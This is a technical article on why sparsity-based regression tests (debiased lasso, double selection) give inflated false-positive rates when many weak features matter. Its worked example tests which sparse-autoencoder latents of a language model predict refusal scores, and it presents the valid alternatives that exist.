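# False positives in sparsity-based coefficient tests when many weak features drive a model's behaviour

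## Testing one feature among thousands

Regression is a standard way to check whether one variable matters to an outcome after adjusting for others. An analyst fits a coefficient to every variable and tests whether the coefficient of interest is zero. The classical tests need more observations than variables. Geneticists and economists often have thousands of genes or candidate controls and far fewer observations, and since about 2010 statisticians have built tests for that situation. Most of these tests assume sparsity, which means that only a few of the variables have coefficients that differ appreciably from zero.

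Researchers who study the internal workings of AI models now measure thousands of features inside a model, sometimes using fewer inputs than features. If hundreds of those features each have a small effect, the sparsity assumption fails, and a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate can have a much higher one.

A researcher might run a language model on 1,000 prompts and record, for each one, the activity of 2,000 SAE latents and a score for some behaviour, such as how strongly the reply refuses the request. The researcher wants to know whether latent j matters to refusal.

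An SAE latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual two equations. The encoder, f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector f of latents, where φ is a simple nonlinear function. The decoder, ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec, rebuilds the activations from f. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in f, so only a few latents are active on any one input, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or grammatical pattern. "Sparse" here means that few latents are active on any one prompt. The coefficient tests need a different kind of sparsity, in which only a few of the 2,000 latents contribute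 to refusal across all prompts, and the first kind does not imply the second.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) comes close to this set-up. The study began with 32,768 latents from a small language model, Pythia-70M, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity so that sentences would outnumber features. The study then compared each latent's regression coefficient with that of a knockoff, a synthetic copy that keeps the correlations among features but carries no extra information about the label, and selected 129 latents.

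### The model and the test

Write z for the activity of latent j on the 1,000 prompts, X for the activity of the other 1,999 latents, and y for the refusal scores. The linear model is

y = zβ + Xγ + ε

where β is the one coefficient under test, γ holds the other 1,999, and ε is noise with standard deviation σ. Zhu and Bradic (2016), in *Significance testing in non-sparse high-dimensional linear models*, split the problem in this way, because γ is a nuisance: the researcher has no interest in it but has to deal with it to learn about β. The null hypothesis is β = 0.

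A p-value is the probability, if β were zero, of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the researcher's. A 5% test rejects the null when the p-value is below 0.05. The test's size, or type I error rate, is the probability that it rejects a true null, so a valid 5% test has size 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false null.

Testing every latent creates a separate problem, because 2,000 valid tests at the 5% level would produce about 100 rejections on average even if all 2,000 nulls were true. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, invites statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. However, the usual corrections require valid p-values, so they do not fix the problem if each individual test has the wrong size.

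### Least squares and the lasso

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. For a single coefficient, this is equivalent to regressing z on X, keeping the residual (the part of latent j's activity that the other latents cannot reproduce), and computing the slope of y on that residual. With 1,999 other latents and only 1,000 prompts, the others can in general reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers exactly. The residual is therefore zero and the slope is zero divided by zero, as Zhang and Zhang (2011) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, some with β = 0 and some without, so the data alone cannot determine whether β is zero.

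The lasso chooses by adding a penalty. It minimises

(1/2n) ‖y − zβ − Xγ‖² + λ (|β| + Σ|γₖ|)

where n is the number of prompts and λ sets how heavily large coefficients count. The absolute value has a kink at zero, and because of that kink the solution sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty also pulls the surviving coefficients toward zero, so the lasso is biased. Its justification is sparsity. If only s coefficients differ from zero and n is large relative to s log p, with p the number of features, the lasso estimates the whole vector almost as accurately as if the researcher had known in advance which s to include.

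A non-zero lasso coefficient is not a test result because it comes with no p-value, as *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) stresses, and a different λ would select a different set of features. Some users of SAE latents have noticed the problem. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) first ranks latents by the size of their lasso-penalised coefficients, then switches to each latent's median rank over several fits, citing the coefficients' bias and their sensitivity to how many features enter. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses a lasso to pick the latents that predict a treatment and a p-value to decide whether the chosen subset is large enough.

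### The debiased lasso

To test β itself, Zhang and Zhang start from the lasso estimates β̂ and γ̂ and add a correction:

β̂_deb = β̂ + rᵀ(y − zβ̂ − Xγ̂) / (rᵀz)

The first term is the lasso's estimate, which the penalty has pulled toward zero. The bracket contains the refusal scores minus the lasso's prediction. If the penalty shrank β̂ too far, some of latent j's contribution remains in the bracket, and the vector r extracts it. To get r, the researcher runs a second lasso, of z on X, and keeps the residual, which is the part of latent j's activity that the other latents do not predict. Least squares would make this residual zero, for the reason already given. The penalty prevents that but leaves r slightly correlated with the columns of X. Dividing by rᵀz puts the correction on the scale of a coefficient.

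Substituting the model for y shows where the estimate can go wrong:

β̂_deb − β = rᵀε / (rᵀz) + rᵀX(γ − γ̂) / (rᵀz)

The piece with ε is noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ‖r‖/|rᵀz|. The researcher can compute this after estimating σ. The test divides β̂_deb by this standard deviation and rejects at the 5% level when the ratio's absolute value exceeds 1.96. The piece with γ − γ̂ is bias, which depends on the lasso's errors in estimating the other 1,999 coefficients. The test doesn't account for this bias, so it is valid only when the bias is negligible.

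*Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) applies the same correction to every coefficient at once, with a matrix M in place of r. Other versions take M to be an estimate of the precision matrix, the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The precision matrix's row for latent j shows which other latents j is linked to when the rest are held fixed, and estimating it usually requires that those links be few. Javanmard and Montanari avoid this requirement by choosing M to minimise the noise subject to a cap on the bias. They still need the coefficients to be sparse. Their bound on the bias is of order s log p / n, while the noise is of order 1/√n, so the proof that the bias is negligible needs s to be much smaller than √n / log p.

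### Double selection

Economists tend to use another procedure, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, introduced. In the terms of the example:

1. Run a lasso of z on X, and note which latents help to predict latent j.
2. Run a lasso of y on X, and note which latents help to predict refusal.
3. Regress y on z and every latent from either list by ordinary least squares, and test β in the usual way.

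The first step, the lasso of z on X, is needed because the lasso for refusal can miss latents whose omission biases the test. Suppose latent k rises by 0.8 on average when latent j rises by one unit, and k has a true coefficient of 0.05 while j has none. With 1,000 prompts and unit-variance noise, an estimate of a single coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03, so the lasso for refusal will probably drop k. Latent j then picks up k's contribution and appears to have a coefficient of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. This omitted-variable bias exceeds the standard error, and a nominal 5% test of latent j would reject about 24% of the time. The lasso of z on X finds k easily because the two latents are strongly linked, so k goes back into the regression.

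In 10,000 simulated datasets, Belloni and colleagues found that the estimate's distribution had two peaks after a single selection step but was close to normal after double selection. Their method requires approximate sparsity in both equations, though neither lasso has to select the controls perfectly. In each equation, s controls must capture nearly everything that matters, leaving a remainder no larger than about √(s/n), and s must again be small relative to √n / log p.

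### Sparse and dense signals

A signal is sparse when the outcome depends on few features relative to the sample size, and dense when it depends on a large share of the features, each with a small coefficient. Sparse and dense signals can be equally strong. If the features are independent and each has variance 1, the variance they contribute to y is the sum of their squared coefficients. One latent with a coefficient of 1 contributes a variance of 1, and so do 400 latents with coefficients of 0.05, since 400 × 0.05² = 1. If the noise also has variance 1, the latents account for half the variance in refusal in both cases.

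The lasso treats the two cases very differently. A coefficient of 1 is more than thirty standard errors from zero. A standard choice of penalty in this literature is σ√(2 log p / n), which is 0.12 for 2,000 latents and 1,000 prompts. With independent features, the lasso sets nearly every coefficient whose estimate is below the penalty to zero. Zhang and Zhang note that no setting of the lasso can reliably find every relevant feature unless all the non-zero coefficients exceed at least half that level, or 0.06. Coefficients of 0.05 are below both levels. The lasso will drop most of the four hundred, and their combined contribution to refusal will stay in the residual scores.

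The sparsity conditions describe rates as n grows, so they give no exact cut-off, but the numbers can still be compared roughly. Here √n / log p is about 4. For normally distributed features, Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Debiasing the Lasso*, weakened the requirement to n / (log p)², or about 17, provided that the researcher knows the covariance of the features or that the precision matrix is sparse enough. Even n / log p, the limit for estimating the coefficients well without testing any of them, is only about 130. The four hundred latents exceed all three limits. Approximate sparsity does not help either. With s = 4 it allows a remainder of roughly 0.06, but dropping all but four of the latents leaves a remainder with a standard deviation of almost 1.

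### Probes, ablation and attribution

The refusal regression is a probe, which is a simple, usually linear model trained to predict a property or behaviour from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network relies on it later in its computation, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes still recovered the property reliably. A probe may also detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may be picking up word identity, since particular words tend to go with particular categories.

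In ablation, the researcher sets an internal activation to zero or to its average, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes. In patching, a related technique, the replacement value comes from a different input. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats both as interventions on an internal object. Because the researcher sets the value instead of only observing it, a correlation between latent j and another latent cannot by itself produce the change. A null result is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, points to networks in which redundant pathways compensate for a removed component, so the removal has no visible effect even though the component normally contributes.

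Attribution gives every component a score for its part in an output. The researcher can compute the scores by intervening on one component at a time, but 2,000 latents on 1,000 prompts would take two million runs of the model. Attribution patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out as an algorithm, approximates them from gradients. It multiplies the change in a latent's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that latent:

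ΔM ≈ (ã − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here M is the output measure, a is the latent's actual activation, and ã is its replacement. One backward pass computes the derivative for every latent. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it can be inaccurate where M is strongly nonlinear in a.

### Three null hypotheses

"Latent j does not matter" can mean three things. The full-model null is that its coefficient is zero when the regression includes all the other features. The submodel null is that its coefficient is zero when the regression includes only the selected features. The intervention null is that changing the latent inside the model leaves the output unchanged.

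Suppose latent x responds to requests about weapons and latent z to the word "gun". Both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the refusal score is y = x + noise. The coefficient of z is 0 when x is also in the regression, but 0.8 if an earlier filter has removed x. Changing z inside the model can change the score if z sits in an earlier layer and the network computes x partly from it. It has no effect if the two latents sit in the same layer and correlate only because prompts that contain the word tend to be about weapons.

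| Wiring | Coefficient of z, x included | Coefficient of z, x left out | Effect on y of raising z by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z and x side by side | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| z feeds into x | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The recorded activations and scores have the same distribution under both wirings, so no regression on them can determine whether the intervention null is true, however large the sample.

The 0.8 is correct as an estimate of the submodel coefficient, but as an estimate of the full-model coefficient it is entirely omitted-variable bias. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, defend the submodel reading, under which the coefficient of an excluded feature is undefined, not zero. In their example, younger people are less likely to buy a gadget overall, because they earn less, but more likely to buy it at any given income. The age coefficient changes sign when income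 is added to the model, and each version answers a legitimate question. The two readings agree only when features are uncorrelated. Submodel coefficients are also the usual target of tests that condition on the lasso's selection. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes that the full-model reading requires strong assumptions, namely that the full model is correct and that its coefficients are sparse. A model is also "full" only relative to a list of candidate features. Enkhbayar's regression contains all 512 latents that passed the activity filter, which makes it a submodel of the regression on the original 32,768.

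The choice of null matters more when signals are dense. Zhu and Bradic note that sparsity cannot be checked in practice and that possibly all the coefficients are non-zero, as when every gene has some bearing on a disease marker. If refusal works like that, the full-model null is false for almost every latent, and a rejection is almost never a false positive in the strict sense. The submodel null is also unlikely to hold exactly, since a zero coefficient would require the contributions of the omitted latents to cancel exactly. The intervention null can hold exactly, at least on a given input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares pairs of clean and corrupted inputs and reports non-zero attribution scores for only about 10,700 to 31,100 of 425,984 latents on each example. The rest had the same activation on both inputs, so swapping the values could change nothing, though a latent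 that has no effect on one pair may have an effect on another. The same set of rejections can therefore contain almost no false positives under one null and many under another, so a false-positive rate has no definite meaning unless its author specifies the null.

True nulls are scarce, but Zhu and Bradic construct one by setting β to exactly zero and giving each of the p other coefficients the same small value a/√p. They show that the size of the usual debiased test exceeds its nominal level whenever a is not zero. The problem remains when β is only close to zero, because the probability of rejection changes smoothly with β. A latent with a true coefficient of 0.001 will test as significant almost exactly as often as one with a coefficient of zero. If the standard error is 0.03, any estimate of that coefficient that passes the 5% threshold is at least 58 times the true value in magnitude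 and is almost as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one.

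## How dense signals raise the false-positive rate

In Zhu and Bradic's dense example, the tested feature z has coefficient β = 0, and each of the p other features has coefficient a/√p. All the features and the noise are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the researcher knows the noise variance. Together, the p other features contribute Xγ to y, and the variance of Xγ is p × a²/p = a². With a = 1 and p = 2,000, each coefficient is only about 0.022, but these features together account for half the variance of y.

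### The size of the debiased test

The lasso sets every coefficient to zero exactly when no feature's average product with the outcome, |xₖᵀy|/n, exceeds the penalty λ. For a weak feature, this average has mean a/√p and standard deviation of about √((1 + a²)/n). The largest of p normal draws is roughly √(2 log p) standard deviations from zero, so the largest average product is about √(2(1 + a²) log p / n). Because 1.5 is slightly above √2, a penalty of 1.5√((1 + a²) log p / n) exceeds all the averages with probability approaching one, as Zhu and Bradic prove.

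The proof uses a penalty of 16√(log p / n), which is large enough for every a between −10 and 10 but far larger than anyone would use in practice. With 1,000 prompts and 2,000 latents, it is 1.39, while the standard choice is 0.12. The proof also requires log p to be small relative to n and p log p to be large relative to n. If p were much smaller, the individual coefficients a/√p would be large enough for a lasso with a sensible penalty to detect.

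With the lasso's estimate at zero, the debiased estimate consists of the correction alone. Because the features are independent, their precision matrix is the identity, and the vector r in the correction is z itself. (Zhu and Bradic note that their result also holds if the researcher estimates the precision matrix by lasso.) The estimate is therefore zᵀy/n, and substituting the model for y gives

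β̃ = zᵀε/n + zᵀXγ/n

The ε term is the noise that the test accounts for, with variance 1/n. In the usual theory, the γ term is a bias that vanishes as the lasso's estimate of γ improves. Here that estimate is zero, so the term remains at full size. It has mean zero, because z is independent of X, and variance a²/n. The estimate of the tested coefficient is therefore centred on the true value, but its variance is (1 + a²)/n, while the test assumes 1/n.

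A test with nominal level α rejects when √n |β̃| exceeds the critical value Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 1.96 for α = 0.05. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Dividing the critical value by √(1 + a²), the actual standard deviation of √n β̃, gives Zhu and Bradic's Theorem 1, which holds in the limit of large n:

size = 2 − 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2) / √(1 + a²) )

| a | Share of the variance of y due to the features | Size of a 5% test | Size of a 1% test |
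|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 85% | 80% |

Since 1/(1 + a²) is the share of variance due to noise, the false-positive rate depends only on α and on how much of the outcome's variance the undetected features explain, not on the number of features or the sample size. Zhu and Bradic highlight a rate of 80% for a 1% test, which requires the undetected features to explain 99% of the variance. When they explain 50%, the inflation is milder but still serious.

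Understating the variance inflates the false-positive rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. In the earlier refusal example, 400 latents together contribute a variance of 1 and the other 1,600 have coefficients of zero. If the lasso returns all zeros, the a = 1 row applies to each null latent. At the 5% level, about 265 of the 1,600 null latents would then test as significant, where a valid test would give 80. A Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests lowers the level to 0.000025 and raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 4.21. With the variance understated by half, each null latent has about a 0.0029 chance of passing that cut-off, or 115 times the intended level. The expected number of false positives is therefore between four and five, instead of the intended 0.04.

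The test can produce false positives even when the lasso estimates the coefficients well. Zhu and Bradic point out that the all-zero estimate is minimax optimal over coefficient vectors of bounded length, meaning that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error. Each coefficient is off by only a/√p, but the test depends on the sum of 2,000 such errors, which can be too large to ignore.

### Does the lasso have to return nothing?

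All zeros is a convenient case for the proof, and a lasso with an ordinary penalty would usually select something. Celentano, Montanari and Wei (2020), in *The Lasso with general Gaussian designs with applications to hypothesis testing*, provide a formula that covers both cases. They study normally distributed features, with p and n of similar size and coefficients that satisfy a form of approximate sparsity. The debiased estimate then behaves as if the noise variance were

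τ² = σ² + R

where R is the mean squared error with which the lasso predicts the noiseless outcome on a new observation. If the lasso returns zeros, it predicts zero every time, so R is the whole variance of the dense signal, a². With σ² = 1 this gives 1 + a², as in Theorem 1.

The formula also shows that selecting a few latents barely lowers the false-positive rate. In the refusal example with the standard penalty of 0.12, the lasso selects about 25 latents, according to an approximate solution of the equations of Celentano and colleagues. Around 17 of these are among the 400 that matter, and the rest get in by chance. Because the lasso selects so few of the 400 and shrinks their coefficients toward zero, R falls only from 1 to about 0.98. A 5% test that takes the noise variance to be 1 then has size 16%, compared with 17% when the lasso selects nothing.

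The false-positive rate is inflated only when the lasso leaves most of the dense signal unexplained and the standard error omits the unexplained part. This can happen without an unrealistically large penalty.

### The inflation disappears when the residuals supply the variance

Theorem 1 assumes that the researcher knows and uses σ². Most researchers have to estimate it, usually from the lasso's residuals. The effect of doing so on the test's size can be derived from Zhu and Bradic's set-up, though they do not state it themselves.

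If the lasso returns all zeros, the residuals are simply the outcomes y. Their mean square, ‖y‖²/n, tends to 1 + a², because the "noise" in the residuals now includes the whole dense signal. The test statistic becomes

√n (zᵀy/n) / √(‖y‖²/n)

The numerator has variance 1 + a², and the squared denominator tends to 1 + a². The ratio is therefore standard normal in the limit, so a 5% test has size 5% for every a. In effect, the procedure becomes an ordinary test of whether z and y are correlated, and they are uncorrelated because z is independent of everything that determines y.

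Understated noise therefore explains all of the 17%, 54% and 80% rates. A test that uses the true noise variance σ² is invalid because the standard error must account for all the variation in the estimate, and σ² accounts for only part of it. Replacing σ² with (1 + a²)σ² makes the test valid. Zhu and Bradic's simulations, in which the debiased test's size exceeds 50%, also use the true variance.

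A careful researcher studying a language model might estimate σ² by sampling several replies to each prompt and measuring how much the refusal scores vary within a prompt. This gives a good estimate of the randomness in the replies, which is a natural meaning for σ², but it excludes the variation between prompts that comes from the weak latents. Using this estimate in the debiased test would inadvertently reproduce the conditions of Theorem 1.

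Residuals can understate the variance too, if the lasso has selected many features and partly fitted the noise. Celentano and colleagues correct for this by estimating τ² as

τ̂² = ‖y − ŷ‖² / ( n (1 − k/n)² )

where ŷ is the lasso's prediction and k is the number of non-zero coefficients. With k = 0 this is ‖y‖²/n again. With 200 selected latents and 1,000 prompts, the raw mean square of the residuals is only 64% of τ̂². Their debiased estimate needs a matching adjustment, which divides the correction term by 1 − k/n. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage on average across features, though not for each feature separately.

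The remedy reduces the test's power. At a = 1 the standard error rises by a factor of √2, so an effect that could be detected with 1,000 prompts in a sparse model needs 2,000 in this one.

### Correlated features produce a bias

Independence is what keeps the estimate centred on zero. The latents of a language model are rarely independent, since many of them respond to overlapping properties of a text. Suppose instead that the tested latent depends slightly on all the others:

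z = Xθ + u

Each entry of θ is b/√p, and u is independent noise with variance 1. The outcome is still y = Xγ + ε with every entry of γ equal to a/√p, so the true β is still zero. Let a = b = 0.3 and p = 2,000, so that each entry of θ and γ is 0.0067. The other latents then explain about 8% of the variance of both z and y, which few researchers would call a strong signal.

Double selection recovered latent k in the earlier example because the lasso of z on X could easily detect a link of 0.8. Here, the correlation between z and any one of the other latents is only about 0.006, while a sample correlation from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. If both lassos select nothing, the last step of double selection regresses y on z alone.

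The slope of that regression tends to the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of z. The covariance is θᵀγ, the sum of 2,000 products that each equal ab/p, so it is ab = 0.09. The variance of z is 1 + b² = 1.09. The slope is therefore

ab / (1 + b²) = 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.083

although latent j has no coefficient at all. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.0315, so the estimate is centred 2.62 standard errors from zero. A 5% test rejects whenever the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens with probability Φ(2.62 − 1.96), or about 75%.

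The debiased lasso does no better. When the lasso of z on X sets every coefficient to zero, r is again equal to z, and the debiased estimate reduces to the same slope.

Estimating the variance from the residuals does not help this time. The comparison with b = 0, where the features are independent, separates the two problems:

| a = 0.3, n = 1,000, 5% test | Variance estimated from residuals | Variance fixed at 1 |
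|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 5% | 6% |
| b = 0.3 | 75% | 77% |

Understating the noise adds only one or two percentage points to the false-positive rate, because at a = 0.3 the assumed variance is only 8% too small. Omitted-variable bias adds about 70 points, so for weak signals of this kind, correcting only the standard error would leave most of the excess false positives.

When b = 0, a rejection is a false positive under both the full-model null and the submodel null. When b = 0.3 and nothing is selected, the submodel contains only z, whose true slope in that submodel is 0.083, so a rejection is a false positive only under the full-model null. A researcher who reports that latent j matters "after controlling for 2,000 other latents" is making the full-model claim.

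### The bias is a product of two errors

The reason double selection works in sparse models also explains why it fails here. *Triple/Double-Debiased Lasso* (Chetverikov, Sørensen and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses a close relative of the procedure, which regresses the residuals of y on the residuals of z. Small errors in just one of the two lassos have no first-order effect on the estimate, a property called Neyman orthogonality. This leaves a second-order term, the product of the two lassos' errors weighted by the covariance of the controls.

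In a sparse model, each lasso's error is of order √(s log p / n), so the product of the two errors is of order s log p / n, which the sparsity condition makes negligible. In the dense example, each lasso estimates zero, so its error is the entire coefficient vector, θ for one and γ for the other. Their product is θᵀγ = ab, which does not depend on n, so the bias stays at 0.083 as n grows while the standard error shrinks.

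More data therefore makes the test worse. The number of standard errors between the centre of the estimate and zero is

√n · ab / √(1 + a² + b²)

With a = b = 0.3, the false-positive rate of the 5% test is about 22% at n = 200, 46% at n = 500, 75% at n = 1,000 and 96% at n = 2,000. By Theorem 1, understated noise instead gives the same rate at every large n.

The problem nearly disappears when both signals are weak enough. At n = 1,000, the formula gives a size of 23% with a = b = 0.2 and 6% with a = b = 0.1, where the other latents explain only 1% of the variance of z and of y. The bias is zero whenever a or b is zero, so a strong signal in just one equation is harmless if the researcher estimates the variance from the residuals.

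The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that all the entries of θ and γ are positive. The latents associated with z all push refusal upward, so the 2,000 tiny contributions add up. If the signs of the products θₖγₖ were random, the contributions would mostly cancel. Their sum would typically be about 0.09/√2,000 = 0.002 in magnitude, and the test's size would stay close to 5%. Partial alignment gives results in between. At n = 1,000, the size would be 8% if 60% of the products were positive and the rest negative, and 26% if 75% were positive.

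Whether real features line up in this way has to be tested, but it is at least plausible for refusal. If many latents respond to aspects of dangerous requests, they will tend to be active together and to raise the refusal score together. A latent that is correlated with them, but whose own coefficient is zero, will then be associated with refusal because of their combined effect.

The product of errors can also matter in models that are much closer to sparse. Chetverikov and colleagues ran simulations with half as many controls as observations, in which each control's coefficient was half the previous one in both equations. With independent controls, the double lasso's nominal 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 63% of the time with 500 observations, 67% with 1,000 and 75% with 2,000. A 5% test of the true value would therefore have rejected it 37%, 33% and 25% of the time. More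 data helped because the penalty falls as the sample grows, which lets the lasso pick up the next few coefficients in the sequence, whereas in the dense example all the coefficients are equally small.

The triple lasso subtracts an estimate of the product term, which raised coverage to between 91% and 93% in the same simulations. But it would not help in the dense example. The correction uses an estimate of the controls' precision matrix, and the method zeroes the row for any control that the lasso of z did not select. If that lasso selects nothing, the correction is zero and the triple lasso gives the same estimate as the double lasso. Keeping all the rows would add noise of order √p/n. With 2,000 controls and 1,000 observations, that is about 0.045, which is larger than the standard error.

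### When both lassos select nothing

The 75% figure depends on both lassos returning all zeros. As before, this happens when no latent's average product with y or z exceeds the penalty. With 1,000 prompts and 2,000 latents, each average has a standard deviation of about 0.033, and the largest is typically about 0.12.

The answer therefore turns on the penalty. A common choice, which Belloni and colleagues recommend for double selection, is

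λ = 1.1 σ Φ⁻¹(1 − ς/(2p)) / √n, with ς = 0.1/log n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the relevant equation. For this example λ is 0.156, and in about 99% of datasets neither lasso selects anything. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, prove a general version of this, in which both lassos probably miss every relevant control if all the coefficients are below half the penalty. The entries of θ and γ, at 0.0067, are less than a tenth of that limit.

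With the smaller penalty of 0.12, the all-zero approximation is no longer accurate, because each lasso selects about half a latent on average, almost always by chance. The bias hardly changes, since it is spread evenly over 2,000 latents and adding one of them to the final regression removes only about a two-thousandth of it. With a much smaller penalty, the lassos would select many more latents, and both the approximation and the 75% figure would become unreliable.

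The approximation still holds with much more data. With 10,000 prompts and the same 2,000 latents, each lasso still returns all zeros about 97% of the time under the recommended penalty, and the 5% test rejects the true null practically every time. The lasso is no longer needed at that sample size, because ordinary least squares on all 2,001 latents has more than enough observations and its test of β has the correct size. Double selection needs far more data to perform as well. Its lassos begin to find individual latents at somewhat more than 50,000 prompts, and the penalty falls to the level of the coefficients only with more than half a million.

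That eventual recovery assumes that p stays fixed. If the researcher trains a larger sparse autoencoder as more prompts are collected, and the same total signal spreads over more latents, each coefficient shrinks like 1/√p. When p grows in proportion to n, the coefficients shrink as fast as the standard errors, but the penalty falls slightly more slowly because it includes log p. The lassos therefore keep missing the coefficients however large n gets, and the test's false-positive rate tends to 100%.

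This example requires that neither equation have a sparse structure that the lasso can exploit. If only a few latents predicted z, the lasso of z on X could find them and remove most of the bias, however dense the signal in y. CorrT, the replacement test that Zhu and Bradic propose, builds on this possibility.

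## When a valid test exists without a sparse signal

A test can be valid with a dense signal if something else about the data is simple or known. Let k be the number of non-zero coefficients in the signal, and let s be the number of non-zero entries in latent j's row of the precision matrix, which is one more than the number of other latents that help to predict latent j. If refusal depends on all 2,000 latents but only three others help to predict latent j, k is 2,000 and s is 4. Standard theory assumes a limit on k, while CorrT and several newer methods can instead assume a limit on s.

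### How sparse the signal must be

The usual condition, k well below √n / log p, comes from a cautious step in the early proofs. The bias of the debiased lasso is a sum over latents of the lasso's error on each coefficient times a small leftover correlation. The early proofs bound this sum by the largest leftover correlation, of order √(log p / n), times the lasso's total absolute error, of order k√(log p / n). The bias is then at most about k log p / √n times the noise, which is of order 1/√n.

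Javanmard and Montanari note that the bound is accurate only if the errors and the correlations match in sign, which is unlikely when the researcher knows the features' covariance. They remove one column of the data, track what changes when it is restored, and prove that the relative bias is of order √(k/n) log p. This gives their weaker limit of n / (log p)² on k. For 1,000 prompts, 2,000 latents and k = 10, the old bound is 2.4 and the new one is 0.76, ignoring constants. If the researcher has to estimate the precision matrix from the same prompts, the smaller of k and s must also be well below √n / log p.

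Cai and Guo (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied the range between √n / log p and n / log p, where the lasso can estimate the coefficients but the usual intervals have no guarantee. They asked how short a confidence interval for one coefficient can be if it must be valid for every signal with up to k non-zero coefficients. The best achievable expected length is of order

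1/√n + k log p / n

In the refusal example, the first term is about 0.03, and the second adds about 0.008 for each non-zero coefficient. The two terms are about equal at k = 4. At k = 130, the second term is about 1, which makes the interval too wide to be useful for studying coefficients of 0.05.

The researcher must also choose k in advance. An interval that is valid up to k = 130 has to be long even if only four latents matter, because the researcher cannot estimate the bias accurately enough from the data to shorten it. Cai and Guo show that this is true for a large set of possible signals. But if the researcher knows the noise level and knows that the features are independent with variance 1, the best length is of order 1/√n for every k up to about n / log p, and the researcher does not need to know k.

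### When the researcher knows how the features are related

Bradic, Fan and Zhu (2018), in *Testability of High-Dimensional Linear Models with Non-Sparse Structures*, remove the upper limit on k altogether. Their starting point is that the tested coefficient equals latent j's row of the precision matrix multiplied by the vector of average products between each latent and the outcome. Each average product is easy to estimate, with an error of order 1/√n. If the researcher knows the row, plugging in the estimates gives

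β̂ = uᵀy / (nσᵤ²), where u = z − Xθ

Here θ and u are the coefficients and residual from regressing latent j on the other latents, and σᵤ² is the variance of u. Bradic and colleagues prove that the error of β̂ is of order 1/√n for any k, even with far more features than observations, provided the sum of the squared coefficients stays bounded.

The other latents cannot bias the estimate, however many contribute to refusal, because u is uncorrelated with all of them. In the correlated example with a = b = 0.3, double selection gave a slope of 0.083 for a latent whose true coefficient is zero. The plug-in estimate is centred on zero, with a standard error of √(1.09/1,000) = 0.033.

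However, the other latents' contributions remain in the estimate as noise. Bradic and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when p is at least about twice n. Even if the outcome has no random noise and the features are independent, no method can estimate β with an error smaller than order 1/√n over all dense signals of bounded size. By contrast, methods related to the lasso can recover the coefficients exactly when the signal is sufficiently sparse and there is no noise. For dense signals, the error also grows in proportion to the signal's size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. If that size grows as fast as √n, the estimate no longer converges with more data.

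Zhu and Bradic (2016), in *Linear Hypothesis Testing in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models*, turn the same idea into a test that does not require the noise variance. For the null β = 0, its statistic is

T = Σ uᵢyᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ²yᵢ²)

The test rejects at the 5% level if |T| exceeds 1.96. The denominator measures the spread of the products in the numerator, so it includes the variation due to the weak latents. This avoids understating the noise, which inflated the debiased test's size. The proof places no limit on k and requires only bounded eighth moments, some noise in the outcome and a well-behaved covariance matrix. But it relies on large samples, and the normal approximation may be poor for an SAE latent that is active on only a handful of the 1,000 prompts.

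A researcher seldom knows θ exactly, but can often estimate it from extra data. Javanmard and Montanari note that in many applications the features are much easier to collect than the outcomes. With a language model, recording activations on another prompt takes one pass, whereas scoring a refusal may take a generated reply and a judge. Suppose the researcher records the 2,000 latents on 100,000 unscored prompts of the same kind and regresses latent j on the rest by ordinary least squares. In the a = b = 0.3 example, the errors in θ would then shift the estimate of β by only about 0.001, while the estimate's standard error is 0.033. The test's size would remain very close to 5%, even though both the signal and latent j's links to the other latents are fully dense.

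### What no test can do without that knowledge

If the researcher has only the original data, s takes over the role that k plays in Cai and Guo's formula. Bradic and colleagues prove that the smallest effect that a valid test can reliably detect is of order

n^(−1/2) + s log p / n

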